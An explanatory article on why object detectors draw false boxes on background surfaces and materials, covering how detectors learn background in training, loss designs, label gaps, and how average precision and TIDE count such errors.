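# Why object detectors mistake background surfaces and materials for objects

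## What does it mean to mistake background for an object?

An object detector is a program that searches an image for particular kinds of object, such as people, dogs or cars, and draws a box around each one it finds. Bolya, Foley and colleagues note in *TIDE* (2020) that its uses range from self-driving cars to tumour detection. A detector may miss an object that is present (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive). In some false positives, the detector draws a box around background, such as a stretch of rock, grass or wall, and labels it a sheep or a person.

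*This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Janelle Shane, 2018) describes the error in a simpler kind of system, Microsoft Azure's computer vision service, which adds captions and tags to images. Given photographs of green, treeless hillsides, the service tagged sheep where there were none. Shane zoomed in on one picture and found no animals. A second was taken near some sheep, but none were in the frame. The service made the same mistake on every landscape of this type. Image-labelling programs also misidentified real sheep in unusual places, calling sheep indoors cats and a sheep in someone's arms a dog. Shane's explanation was that such programs match patterns, so they label a combination of fur-like texture and plenty of green as "sheep". She showed only a handful of pictures and did not count how often the service handled an empty hillside correctly, so her examples don't show how common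 the error is.

Azure's service tagged and captioned the photograph as a whole and drew no boxes, so nobody could point to the patch of hillside that it had taken for a sheep. Later vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, made the same kind of mistake. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes an automatic search for real photographs on which these models wrongly indicate that an object is present. For three models and 380 object classes, the search found more than 19,000 clusters of similar photographs, about 950,000 images in all. The clusters show that the errors recur across similar scenes, as they did with Shane's hillsides. The total is a poor guide to how often the models go wrong in ordinary use, because the search went looking for failures.

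Evidence from taggers does not carry over directly to detectors. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that detectors are trained on the location and size of each object, while image classifiers only learn to connect a whole picture with a class. A detector that reports a sheep also gives its location, which makes its mistakes easier to examine.

### What a detector takes in and returns

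A detector takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To produce this list, it examines many more candidate regions than it returns and scores each one for every class it was trained on. Few of these regions contain anything of interest. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, stress that a detector must therefore be good at rejecting regions as well as recognising objects.

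In the last step, the program discards every box that scores below a threshold chosen by whoever runs the detector. Suppose a photograph shows two sheep beside a boulder, and the detector labels all three "sheep", scoring the animals 0.94 and 0.71 and the boulder 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, all three boxes appear. A threshold of 0.6 removes only the boulder, and a threshold of 0.8 also removes one of the real sheep. The design of a detector does not guarantee that false boxes score lower than true ones. If the boulder had scored 0.80, any threshold that removed it would also have removed a real sheep.

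Researchers judge a detector's box by comparing it with boxes drawn by human annotators. They measure the agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, if an annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together the boxes cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. If the detector's box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 5,000 pixels, the total area is 15,000, and the IoU drops to about 0.33.

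A common rule accepts a detection if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with a labelled object. The box that is 20 pixels off passes, and the box that is 50 pixels off fails. Yet the failed box has plainly found the object and merely placed it badly. Bolya and colleagues therefore sort false positives into types, and they count a detection as a background error only if its IoU with every labelled object in the image is 0.1 or less. Such a box lies somewhere that the annotators left empty, or nearly so. (How these errors enter average precision, the standard score for detectors, is a separate matter.)

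### Things and stuff

In ordinary speech, the background is whatever lies behind the subject of a picture. Vision researchers distinguish more exactly between "things", which are countable objects with a shape, such as a dog or a cup, and "stuff", which is material or surface without a fixed shape, such as grass, gravel or sky.

Interest in stuff owes a good deal to the vision scientist Edward Adelson. In *On seeing stuff*, Adelson (2001) observed that researchers had studied the perception of objects much more than the perception of materials. In a talk under the same title, Adelson (2002) gave the example of a household robot that finds something white on a kitchen counter. It could be spilt sugar, a napkin or cream cheese, and each needs different handling, so the robot has to recognise the material. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018), which defines a task that covers things and stuff together,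 credits Adelson with raising the importance of the subject. His 2001 paper offers a perspective, and he writes in the programme of an anniversary symposium by Paulun and Fleming (2025), *25 Years of Seeing ‘Stuff’*, that it contains no experimental results or theorems.

In COCO, the most used detection dataset, annotators had outlined objects of 80 thing classes in everyday photographs. For *COCO-Stuff* (2016), Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari added 91 classes of stuff and had annotators mark them, pixel by pixel, in all 164,000 images. Stuff covers 69.1% of the pixels labeled as either stuff or things, so by area, most of what a detector has to reject in such photographs is surface and material.

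Caesar and colleagues also collected the criteria that earlier researchers had used to tell things from stuff. Things have characteristic sizes and identifiable parts, such as the wheel of a car, whereas a piece of grass is still grass. Stuff is hard to count and typically highly textured. The border is not sharp, since a large number of people can count as a crowd, and some furniture can pass for either, depending on how the photograph shows it.

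Adelson noted in the summary of another talk that objects are things, but they consist of stuff. A sheep has wool and an aeroplane has a metal skin, but similar surfaces also appear where there is no sheep or aeroplane. This matters for false detections because a material can look locally like part of an object without belonging to one.

In detector training, "background" means every part of an image that no labelled box covers. This includes stuff such as grass, but also an elephant if the dataset has no elephant class, or a sheep that an annotator overlooked. Understanding a detector's errors starts with understanding how it learns from this mixed category. The mixture also complicates counting those errors, because researchers count very different detections as the same kind of error.

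### What may lie inside the box

In the simplest case, the detector draws a box on a bare surface. Dhamija and colleagues show a scene in which a detector labelled simple background as a train with a confidence of 0.86. The surface may also be where an object is expected. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) examines checks for missing parts, such as whether an instrument is missing after surgery, and demonstrates that three popular detectors can report absent objects at their expected locations. In both examples, the region doesn't contain the reported object, and there need not be a different object there that the detector misidentified.

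In other cases the box contains a real object, but of a class the detector was not trained on. Lau and colleagues ran EfficientDet-D7, which was trained on COCO's 80 classes, on photographs from Open Images, a larger collection with 600 classes. The detector labelled a shark as an airplane, a coin as a clock and a moth as an umbrella. COCO has no class for sharks, coins or moths, so by its labels all three are background. The detector found something with a shape and an outline and gave it the closest label it had. Lau and colleagues note that the shark's fin looks like an airplane's tail. In a dataset with a shark class, the same box would count as a confusion between two classes. Whether such a mistake counts as a background false positive therefore depends on the list of classes as much as on the detector.

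Finally, the detector may be right and the annotations wrong. In Open Images, the dataset's makers first recorded which classes each image contained, and annotators then drew boxes only for the recorded classes. Lau and colleagues describe a hypothetical photograph of a horse and a pig whose record lists only the horse. The pig gets no box, so a detector that finds it is scored as having made a false positive.

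These situations call for different remedies. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) wrote in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* that different types of false positive probably need different solutions, and the same applies within the background category.

- **Bare surfaces.** Developers can photograph gravel, walls and hillsides without any target object and add the pictures to the training set. Dhamija and colleagues place grass, trees and sky among the things that a detector should learn to ignore in training. The difficulty is to find the surfaces that cause trouble and to include enough of them.
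- **Untaught objects.** A shark class would take care of sharks, but there would always be another missing class. No dataset can sample every kind of object that a detector might meet, as Dhamija and colleagues argue, and they call it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects of which its training contained no examples. A general remedy would need some way to respond to unfamiliar objects as such.
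- **Missed labels.** Here the annotation needs correcting and the detector does not. Treating the detection as an error can even do harm. If a developer gathers all the false positives from a test and feeds them back as examples of background, the unlabelled pig becomes a lesson in ignoring pigs.

A developer therefore has to look at the boxes, not just count background errors, before choosing a remedy. Readers often cannot separate the different kinds of background error using published figures. The background category of Hoiem and colleagues includes both detections on highly textured areas and confusions with unlabelled objects. Dhamija and colleagues similarly complain that the standard tests of their time penalised false detections without separating those on unknown objects from those on random background textures.

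Most published tests for false detections measure how detectors respond to objects they were not trained to recognize. Dhamija and colleagues designed their test for such objects, not for bare textures. Lau and colleagues began with 43,860 images on which EfficientDet-D7 had made at least one mistake with a confidence above 0.8. Annotators then checked whether the original label was correct and whether a person could obviously classify the object in the box, and they rejected objects that were blurred, partly hidden or badly framed. Only 7,934 images, or 18.1%, passed. The check protects the test against missed labels, but a box on bare gravel contains no object to classify, so this kind of filter will tend to reject it too. Lau and colleagues do not report how many of the 35,926 rejected images showed bare surfaces.

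There is less evidence about bare surfaces than about untaught objects such as sharks and coins, partly because bare surfaces are harder to test. Researchers can test a detector on untaught objects by using the existing labels in a dataset with more classes than the detector was taught. For bare surfaces, someone has to confirm that the region in the box contains no object, which ordinary detection datasets do not record. Pixel labels like those in COCO-Stuff could help by showing whether a box contains only gravel or wall. Results for untaught objects and bare surfaces should be kept separate, since a finding about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

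Researchers have proposed three causes for these errors: texture, context and training data. A detector may respond to a local surface pattern, such as fur or the sheen of metal, wherever it occurs. The surrounding scene may also raise the score of a class that usually appears there, as Shane's hillsides suggest. Finally, the training photographs may contain too few examples of a surface, an object or a whole setting. COCO, for example, contains few underwater pictures because none of its 80 classes is a fish.

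## How does a detector learn what is background?

Annotators draw boxes around sheep, cars and people in training photographs, but they don't mark the background. The training program compares the detector's candidate boxes with the annotators' boxes and uses those that match none as examples of background to reject.

A detector is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each training step, the program runs the network on a few photographs and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the candidates' scores are from the right answers. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. A detector therefore learns to reject gravel only if the loss includes candidates on gravel or something similar.

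### Which candidates become background

Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, describe a detector that works in two stages. The first stage lays nine boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors, over each of about 2,400 positions in the photograph. That makes about 21,600 candidates, and the network scores each one for whether it contains an object of any class. In training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. The program ignores most anchors in between. (It makes an exception for the anchor that best fits each labelled box, so that every object has at least one positive example.)

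The second stage takes the best-scoring boxes from the first and gives each a class. In *Fast R-CNN* (2015), Girshick trained this stage on boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 as objects and boxes with an IoU from 0.1 up to 0.5 as background. RetinaNet, which Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), has a single stage that classifies about 100,000 candidate boxes directly. In training, a candidate counts as an object if its IoU is at least 0.5 and as background if its IoU is below 0.4.

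Suppose an annotator has drawn one box, 200 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, around a sheep standing on gravel. The rules would treat five candidates as follows:

| Candidate | IoU | Faster R-CNN, first stage | Faster R-CNN, second stage | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, 20 pixels too far right | 0.82 | object | object | object |
| Same size, 80 pixels too far right | 0.43 | unused | background | unused |
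| Same size, 120 pixels too far right | 0.25 | background | background | background |
| 50 × 50 pixels of wool on the sheep's flank | 0.125 | background | background | background |
| Same size, on bare gravel | 0 | background | unused | background |

The box that contains only wool counts as background throughout. These detectors therefore get many training examples in which a patch of wool is not a sheep, which should make them less likely to box anything woolly. But the network's score for an anchor can depend on a wider area of the photograph, 171 or 228 pixels across in the two networks that Ren and colleagues tried. The network could therefore learn to reject a patch of wool only when there is more sheep around it, which might not help it reject a patch of woolly-looking rock.

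The bare gravel never enters the second stage's training, because it overlaps no labelled object. Girshick remarks that the lower overlap limit of 0.1 seems to select hard examples. The limit also means that the second stage learns nothing from photographs without labelled objects. In use, the first stage still passes on its best-scoring boxes (300 per photograph in one of Ren and colleagues' set-ups), so the second stage must classify boxes on an empty hillside after training only on boxes that overlapped an object. Developers can include such background boxes in training by lowering the limit to zero.

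Recent detectors in the YOLO family, which developers use widely for real-time work, have no fixed IoU limit. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe one that predicts a box at each point of a grid. For each labelled object, the training program takes the grid points that lie inside the object's box and ranks them by

alignment = pᵅ × IoUᵝ

where p is the score that the point currently gives to the correct class and IoU compares its predicted box with the label. In the training code published by Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, α is 0.5 and β is 6. A point with a score of 0.3 and an IoU of 0.9 gets 0.55 × 0.53 = 0.29. A point with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.6 gets only 0.95 × 0.047 = 0.04, so the well-placed box wins by a wide margin. YOLO26 has two output branches. In one, the ten best points for each object become positive examples. In the other,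 which produces the final boxes by default, only one does.

All remaining points count as background. A point on gravel outside every labelled box is always background, but a point on the sheep may be a positive example at one step and background at the next, because the ranking depends on the network's own predictions. If an object is so small that no grid point falls inside its labelled box, it supplies no positive example, while the points around it still count as background. Jocher and colleagues prevent this by enlarging such boxes while the program chooses the points.

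*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that does not use anchors or grids. DETR makes a fixed number of predictions, many more than there are objects in a typical photograph (COCO photographs have seven labelled objects on average). Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction, choosing the set of pairs with the best overall match in class and position. The correct answer for every unpaired prediction is "no object". If a photograph shows two sheep and the detector makes 100 predictions, the correct answer for 98 of them is "no object", even if one of the 98 is an excellent second box around one of the sheep. DETR's "no object" class therefore includes duplicate predictions as well as background.

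### How each design scores an empty patch

The second stage of Faster R-CNN treats background as one more class. For every candidate, the network computes a raw number z for each of the object classes and one for background. A formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into scores. With COCO's 80 classes, and background as number 0, the score for class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₈₀))

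The 81 scores add up to 1. The loss for a candidate is −ln(p), where p is the score given to the correct label. A background candidate with a background score of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 contributes 2.30.

A detector can give a high object score to a patch that resembles nothing in the training photographs, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. If the patch gets 4 for sheep, 2 for background and −4 for each of the other 79 classes, the sheep score is 0.86. Lowering all 81 raw numbers by 6 gives sheep −2 and background −4, but the sheep score is still 0.86. Low numbers for every class might be a sign that nothing fits, but softmax removes that information. The detector rejects the patch only if the background number is higher than the others, and training has raised that number only for patches like the background examples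 it used.

RetinaNet has no background class. It computes each class score separately from that class's own raw number:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A candidate is background if all 80 scores are low. Here the level of the raw number matters, since 4 gives a sheep score of 0.98 and −2 gives 0.12. Lin and colleagues also set the network up so that every score starts at about 0.01. An unfamiliar patch with little that the network has learned to respond to will probably keep a low score. But if a boulder has a pale, curly crust of lichen that raises the sheep number, there is no separate background number to pull the score down. The formulas alone do not show which design makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar patches.

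Lin and colleagues designed their loss for a different difficulty, the huge number of candidates that are plainly background. With the ordinary loss, a background candidate with a score of s contributes −log(1 − s). At a score of 0.01 this is only 0.01, but 100,000 such candidates add up to 1,005. A boulder with a sheep score of 0.8 contributes 1.6, or less than 0.2% of the total, so the program has little reason to correct it. The focal loss multiplies each background candidate's contribution by a power of its score. Lin and colleagues found that the square worked best:

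focal loss for a background candidate = −s² × log(1 − s)

Now the 100,000 easy candidates contribute 0.10 in total and the boulder contributes 1.03, about 91% of the background loss, so the program adjusts the weights mainly to lower the boulder's score. (Lin and colleagues also apply a constant factor to all background candidates, which doesn't change these proportions.) The focal loss only reweights background examples already in the dataset, so the correction works only for boulders that appear in the training photographs.

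Not every detector with separate class scores uses the focal loss. Ultralytics' code includes a focal loss, but its standard detection loss for YOLO adds up the ordinary loss over all locations and classes. This can still work because the easy scores fall during training. If YOLO's 8,400 locations have sheep scores of 0.01, they contribute 84 together, far more than the boulder's 1.6. Once the scores have fallen to 0.0001, they contribute 0.84, about half as much as the boulder. Some other detectors combine YOLO's way of choosing positives with a focal weighting, including the detector for local flaws in enhanced pictures described in *Fine-Grained Anomaly Perception in Wild UGC-Enhanced Images* (2026).

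In the original DETR, "no object" is an extra class in a softmax, so an unfamiliar patch meets the same problem as in Faster R-CNN: only the differences between raw numbers count. Carion and colleagues also divide the loss for "no object" by ten, because so many predictions have that answer. The effect on doubtful patches is easy to work out in a simplified case with one class. Suppose that, among predictions on a certain kind of woolly shape, one in ten is really a sheep. The ordinary loss is lowest when the detector gives all of them a score of 0.1. With the background loss divided by ten, the best score is

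0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.53

A threshold of 0.5 would accept all these shapes, although nine in ten are not sheep. Carion and colleagues compare their weighting to Faster R-CNN's use of only a sample of its background candidates. Ren and colleagues draw 256 anchors per photograph and aim for up to half of them to be objects, while Girshick makes a quarter of his examples objects. In both cases, objects are far more common among the training examples than among the candidates in a photograph, which raises the scores of ambiguous patches in the same way. Ultralytics' version of DETR's loss uses a focal loss by default, so the 0.53 figure does not apply to it.

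In all these designs, the correct label for a training candidate is either one of the listed classes or background. The loss does not reward a detector for treating a patch as unfamiliar, so its score on an unfamiliar patch comes from what it learned on other patches.

### The arithmetic of many candidates

A detector can be right about nearly every candidate and still produce false boxes regularly, because it scores so many. YOLO26's denser output branch scores 8,400 locations. At an image size of 640 by 640 pixels, they form three grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 points, which have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 locations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each location has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a false score above the threshold. The expected number of false boxes is then

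8,400 × 0.00001 = 0.084 per photograph

or one in every twelve photographs. A camera that takes a picture every second would produce about 7,260 false boxes a day. To bring this down to one a day, the chance per location would have to be about 1 in 726 million. RetinaNet, with its 100,000 candidates, would average one false box per photograph at the original rate. The second stage of Faster R-CNN scores only a few hundred boxes, but the first stage has picked them for looking like objects, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be much harder to reach there.

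This average holds whether or not the errors are independent, but the way they are spread over the photographs depends on it. If they were independent, about 8% of photographs would contain a false box and very few would contain more than one. However, a detector is likely to repeat a mistake within a photograph. Ren and colleagues' first stage applies the same weights at every position, so if one patch of gravel looks enough like a sheep to be mistaken for one, other patches of that gravel probably do too. Neighbouring candidates also draw on overlapping areas of the photograph. Girshick acknowledges that boxes from the same image are correlated. He was concerned that this might slow down training, but found that it did not in practice.

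The illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000 could be an average over very uneven rates. For example, 99 photographs in 100 might carry no risk, while the last shows a kind of gravel on which each location has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false score. That photograph would have 8.4 expected false boxes, and the average over all hundred would still be 0.084. A test on a mixed set of photographs would therefore show a low error rate, but a detector installed in front of this gravel would average a hundred times as many errors per picture.

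Many detectors also reduce the number of boxes through non-maximum suppression, which discards a box if it overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same class. Several false boxes on one boulder may therefore end up as one. YOLO26's default branch instead learns to avoid duplicates and returns at most 300 boxes. Neither method helps when each of twenty boulders on a beach has a single false box.

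### What the labels leave out

Any sheep the annotators overlooked counts as background during training. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) describes how this makes a YOLO detector worse, because the loss counts correct predictions on unlabelled examples as false positives.

The penalty depends on how confident the detector is. If it gives the overlooked sheep a score of 0.9, the ordinary loss is 2.3, about 230 times the loss for a patch of gravel with a score of 0.01. The focal loss widens this ratio to nearly two million because it concentrates on background candidates with high scores. It cannot distinguish a boulder that looks like a sheep from an unlabeled sheep. Lin and colleagues note that the focal loss does the opposite of "robust" losses in statistics, which limit the influence of examples with large errors. Emphasizing those examples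 is useful as long as the labels are right.

A few randomly missing labels do little harm. If annotators miss one sheep in twenty at random, the ordinary loss is lowest when the detector gives a typical sheep a score of about 0.95, instead of close to 1 as with complete labels. Omissions that follow a pattern do more harm. If annotators skip half of all distant sheep, the best score for a distant sheep is about 0.5, and the detector will miss many of them at common thresholds. Because missing labels in the training data push scores down, they mostly cause false negatives and are an unlikely cause of boxes on bare rock.

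In a test set, missing labels have the reverse effect and raise the number of measured false positives. If annotators have boxed 950 of 1,000 sheep and a detector finds 90% of both the labelled and unlabelled ones, it finds 855 labelled and 45 unlabelled sheep. If it also draws 60 boxes on bare ground, it is charged with 105 false positives, 43% of which are actually sheep. Because Open Images' labels have gaps, Lau and colleagues had people relabel all objects of COCO's 80 classes before testing detectors on Open Images photographs.

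The choice of training photographs also limits what a detector can learn about background. According to Lau and colleagues, COCO's images came from Flickr searches related to its 80 classes, so almost every image shows at least one of them. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) built a new test from COCO's 5,000 validation images and had to set aside the 48 without an annotated object, slightly less than 1%. If the proportion is the same in the 118,287 training images, about 1,100 of them show nothing that a detector should report.

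COCO has many examples of ordinary surfaces. One picture of a sheep on a hillside supplies thousands of background candidates on grass. An image tagger like the one that reported sheep on Shane's empty hillsides gets no such examples, because its labels apply to the whole picture. COCO has few examples of places and surfaces that seldom appear in a photograph with any of its 80 classes. Its training images include plenty of pavement, because cars and people stand on it, but may include very little sea bed.

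Lau and colleagues looked for such gaps by analyzing their Natural Adversarial Objects (NAO), a test set of photographs on which a detector made confident mistakes. They used a separate neural network, trained to classify images, to turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that is similar for photographs with similar content. They did this for NAO, the COCO training images, and the Open Images training images, which represented photographs in general. They then used a method called UMAP to place all the photographs on a flat map.

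In some regions of the map, COCO's photographs were much sparser than those of Open Images, and several of these regions were dense with NAO photographs. Lau and colleagues examined three such clusters. The detector had labelled fish as birds in one, insects as umbrellas in another, and vans as trucks in the third. They call these regions COCO's blind spots and trace them to the Flickr searches.

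The map supports this explanation only loosely. Lau and colleagues identify the dense and sparse regions by looking at the plot and give no figures for them, and UMAP can distort density when it reduces 2,048 dimensions to two. The embedding also describes the whole photograph, while the mistake concerns one box in it. More importantly, the fish cluster differs from COCO in two ways, because COCO has few underwater scenes and no label for fish. A detector might have learned to reject fish as background if it had seen thousands of them unlabelled, but after seeing thousands of empty underwater scenes it might still call a fish a bird, since the fish would be new to it. Separating the two explanations would require training detectors with one gap filled at a time. NAO is also a collection of mistakes about objects, so the map offers no direct evidence about bare sand or rock.

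### Cameras that do not move

A detector can also learn the wrong thing from a labelled box, because the box contains more than the object. Few objects are rectangular, so some of the scene shows in the corners of the box, and a branch or a post may stand in front of the object. These extras differ from box to box in a varied collection of photographs, but they repeat in images from a security camera that always points the same way.

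Qian, Lee and colleagues (2021) call this "background visual content leaking" in *Object Detection Improvement Using a Foreground Occupancy Map*, a patent assigned to the video-surveillance company ObjectVideo Labs. In their example, a tree branch partly hides the vehicles behind it, and if it appears inside many vehicle boxes, a detector may learn to report the branch as a vehicle. The detector may also draw a box around an empty part of a parking lot where vehicles often stood in the training images, or mistake any object near a crosswalk for a person.

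Minimising the loss during training could teach a detector to mistake background for an object. Suppose a kerb beside a parking space is visible in 1,000 training pictures, and in 900 of them a car is parked there and the annotator's box includes the kerb. If the detector relied on the kerb alone, it would minimise the ordinary loss by giving that spot a vehicle score of 0.9. The car is better evidence because it appears in exactly the 900 pictures with a label, so enough training should favour it. But the kerb is easy to learn because it always looks the same, while cars vary in colour and shape. The 100 pictures of the empty space are the only evidence against relying on the kerb. If a developer discards them because they contain no cars, the kerb predicts the label as reliably as the car does in the remaining pictures.

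A detector that applies the same weights everywhere in the image has to learn what the kerb looks like, possibly together with its surroundings, rather than simply memorise its position in the frame. It could therefore make the same mistake at another site with a similar kerb. Girshick notes that the area of the image that affects a box's score often spans the whole picture, so the scene outside the box can contribute too.

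Qian and colleagues propose a way to recognise this kind of error. They record how often each pixel of a camera's view lay inside a labelled box in the training images. A pixel that was inside a box in 100 of 1,000 images gets a value of 0.1. They average these values over the area of each false detection. A high average means the detector has reported an object where objects often stood, which suggests it has learned the scene behind them. This evidence is circumstantial, because any false detection near a busy driveway will get a high average, whatever caused it. Qian and colleagues use the average to decide how strongly to correct the detector in further training. Their patent gives no measurement of how many false detections at fixed cameras arise in this way.

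## How are false detections on background counted?

Published tests seldom include a count of the boxes a detector draws on empty kerbs or boulders. Most give a score called average precision (AP), which *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) describes as the de facto standard. AP combines false detections of every kind with missed objects, and a detector can draw many boxes on background without lowering its AP.

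### Average precision

To compute AP for one class, such as sheep, the test program collects the detector's sheep boxes from all the test photographs, sorts them by confidence score and marks each one as correct or false. It then works down the list and computes two figures after every box:

precision = correct boxes so far / all boxes so far

recall = correct boxes so far / all labelled sheep

Each false box lowers precision, and each correct box raises recall. The program then smooths precision by replacing its value at each level of recall with the highest value at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the smoothed precision-recall curve, so with 10 labelled sheep, each correct box adds one tenth of the smoothed precision at its level of recall.

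Suppose the detector finds 8 of the 10 sheep, all with scores above 0.6, and draws no false boxes. Precision is 1 at every correct box, so AP is 8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. Now suppose the detector also labels 100 rocks as sheep, with scores between 0.3 and 0.6. These boxes rank below all the correct ones, so precision at each correct box is still 1 and AP stays at 0.8. But with a score threshold of 0.3, the detector returns 108 boxes, of which only 8 contain sheep.

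AP is very different if the detector draws just 8 false boxes but scores them all higher than the boxes on the real sheep. Precision rises to 8/16 = 0.5 by the last correct box. Smoothing applies this value to the whole curve, so AP is 8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| Boxes, from highest score to lowest | AP | Precision at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 correct | 0.8 | 100% |
| 8 correct, then 100 false | 0.8 | 7% |
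| 8 false, then 8 correct | 0.4 | 50% |

The detector with 100 false boxes gets twice the AP of the detector with eight because AP measures how well the scores separate correct boxes from false ones. A threshold of 0.6 would remove all 100 false boxes without losing a sheep, while no threshold could remove the eight high-scoring ones without losing the sheep too. *Beyond mAP* (2022) considers it desirable that a confident false positive lowers AP more than a doubtful one. But the user has to know that 0.6 is the right threshold, and *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that AP does not provide one. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) warns that low-scoring false positives barely affect AP even when they are numerous and potentially dangerous.

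Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *From COCO to COCO-FP* that a false box lowers AP only if it scores higher than some correct box. If the detector in the example had also found the last two sheep, with scores of 0.2, the false boxes on the 100 rocks would have reduced AP from 1 to 0.82. The penalty for boxes on rock therefore depends partly on how the detector scores the sheep that are hardest to detect.

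A low AP also does not show whether a detector missed objects or made false detections. A detector that finds only 4 of the 10 sheep and makes no false detections has an AP of 0.4, the same as the detector with eight confident mistakes.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all classes. For COCO, researchers usually also average over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and report the result on a scale of 0 to 100.

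### Sorting errors by type

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012) sort false positives into four types: badly placed or duplicate boxes on the right object, confusions with similar classes, confusions with dissimilar classes, and background errors, which cover everything else. They take these false positives from the N most confident detections of each class, where N is the number of objects of that class in the test set.

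*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, summarises the results for two detectors. Confusion with background usually made up around 20% of the false positives, and the highest share was 33%, for cars. The guide describes this as relatively low and notes that most false positives were on real objects from the detectors' list of classes.

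These shares are weak evidence about safety. They describe detectors older than any of the designs in the previous section, and they cover only the most confident detections. More importantly, a share doesn't measure how often a detector makes false detections on background. If a detector makes 1,000 false detections in a day, 20% is still 200 boxes on background. The share can also rise while that count stays at 200, because a detector that gets better at placing its boxes on real objects makes fewer false detections of other kinds.

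TIDE, the toolbox by Bolya and colleagues, uses all detections and includes missed objects. It sorts errors into six types, using IoU limits of 0.5 and 0.1, and defines a correction for each:

| Error | Rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the label |
| Localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | Move the box |
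| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class that a higher-scoring box has already matched | Delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every labelled object | Delete the box |
| Missed | A labelled object that the detector did not find and that no classification or localisation error accounts for | Leave the object out of the count |

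TIDE measures how much one type of error matters by correcting all errors of that type and no others, then computing AP again. The increase in AP is the weight of that type. In the example with eight confident false boxes on rock, deleting them raises AP from 0.4 to 0.8, so background errors have a weight of 0.4. Leaving the two missed sheep out of the count raises AP from 0.4 to 0.5, so missed objects have a weight of 0.1.

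In the example with 100 low-scoring boxes on rock, deleting all the boxes doesn't change AP. TIDE weights background errors by their effect on AP, so it would give them a weight of zero here. It can therefore show which kinds of error lower a detector's AP, but not how many false boxes a user will see.

COCO's own analysis program corrects one type of error at a time and keeps the earlier corrections, so the result depends on the order. With the eight confident boxes on rock, correcting background errors first raises AP by 0.4. If the program first leaves out the missed sheep, correcting background errors raises AP by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. The program corrects background errors second to last. When Bolya and colleagues corrected them before classification errors, background errors appeared to contribute much less. Another group had used COCO's procedure and concluded that background errors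 were much more important than any other type, a conclusion Bolya and colleagues call dubious.

With TIDE's own procedure, background errors were the third-largest source of lost AP in a test of Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects. On COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, its AP was 61.7 out of 100. Missed objects had lowered it by 7.0 points, badly placed boxes by 6.2 and background errors by 4.1. At a threshold of 0.9, badly placed boxes lowered AP by 55.1 points and background errors by only 0.3, although the boxes on background were the same. COCO's usual score includes such strict thresholds in its average, so it is even less sensitive to background errors than AP at 0.5.

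TIDE also provides some evidence on how a detector's design affects these errors. RetinaNet had one of the lowest background errors of the detectors that Bolya and colleagues compared on COCO, and it missed slightly fewer objects than Mask R-CNN. They credit the focal loss for this. Hybrid Task Cascade, which has a component for finding objects that look like background, missed the fewest objects but had nearly the highest background error. These results come from ordinary COCO photographs, so they do not show how either detector would handle an unfamiliar surface.

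### Have background errors stopped falling?

Liu and colleagues used TIDE to compare three detectors on COCO: Mask R-CNN (40.1 mAP), RTMDet (52.8) and YOLOv9 (55.6). Other types of error shrank as the detectors improved, but background errors stayed high. Liu and colleagues conclude that detectors have made little progress against background false positives, and built their COCO-FP test set to examine the problem.

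The way TIDE calculates errors may also explain part of this result. Suppose a detector finds 8 of 10 sheep but gives higher scores to eight false boxes, four on rocks and four on dogs. Its AP is 0.4, and deleting the boxes on rocks raises it to 0.53. An improved version no longer confuses dogs with sheep, so its AP starts at 0.53, and deleting the same four boxes on rocks raises it to 0.8. The gain from removing background errors has doubled from 13 points to 27, although the detector makes the same mistakes on rocks. Bolya and colleagues cite this effect as a reason not to correct errors one after another, but it also affects comparisons between weak and strong detectors. TIDE's measure of background error can therefore stay high even when a detector puts fewer boxes on background.

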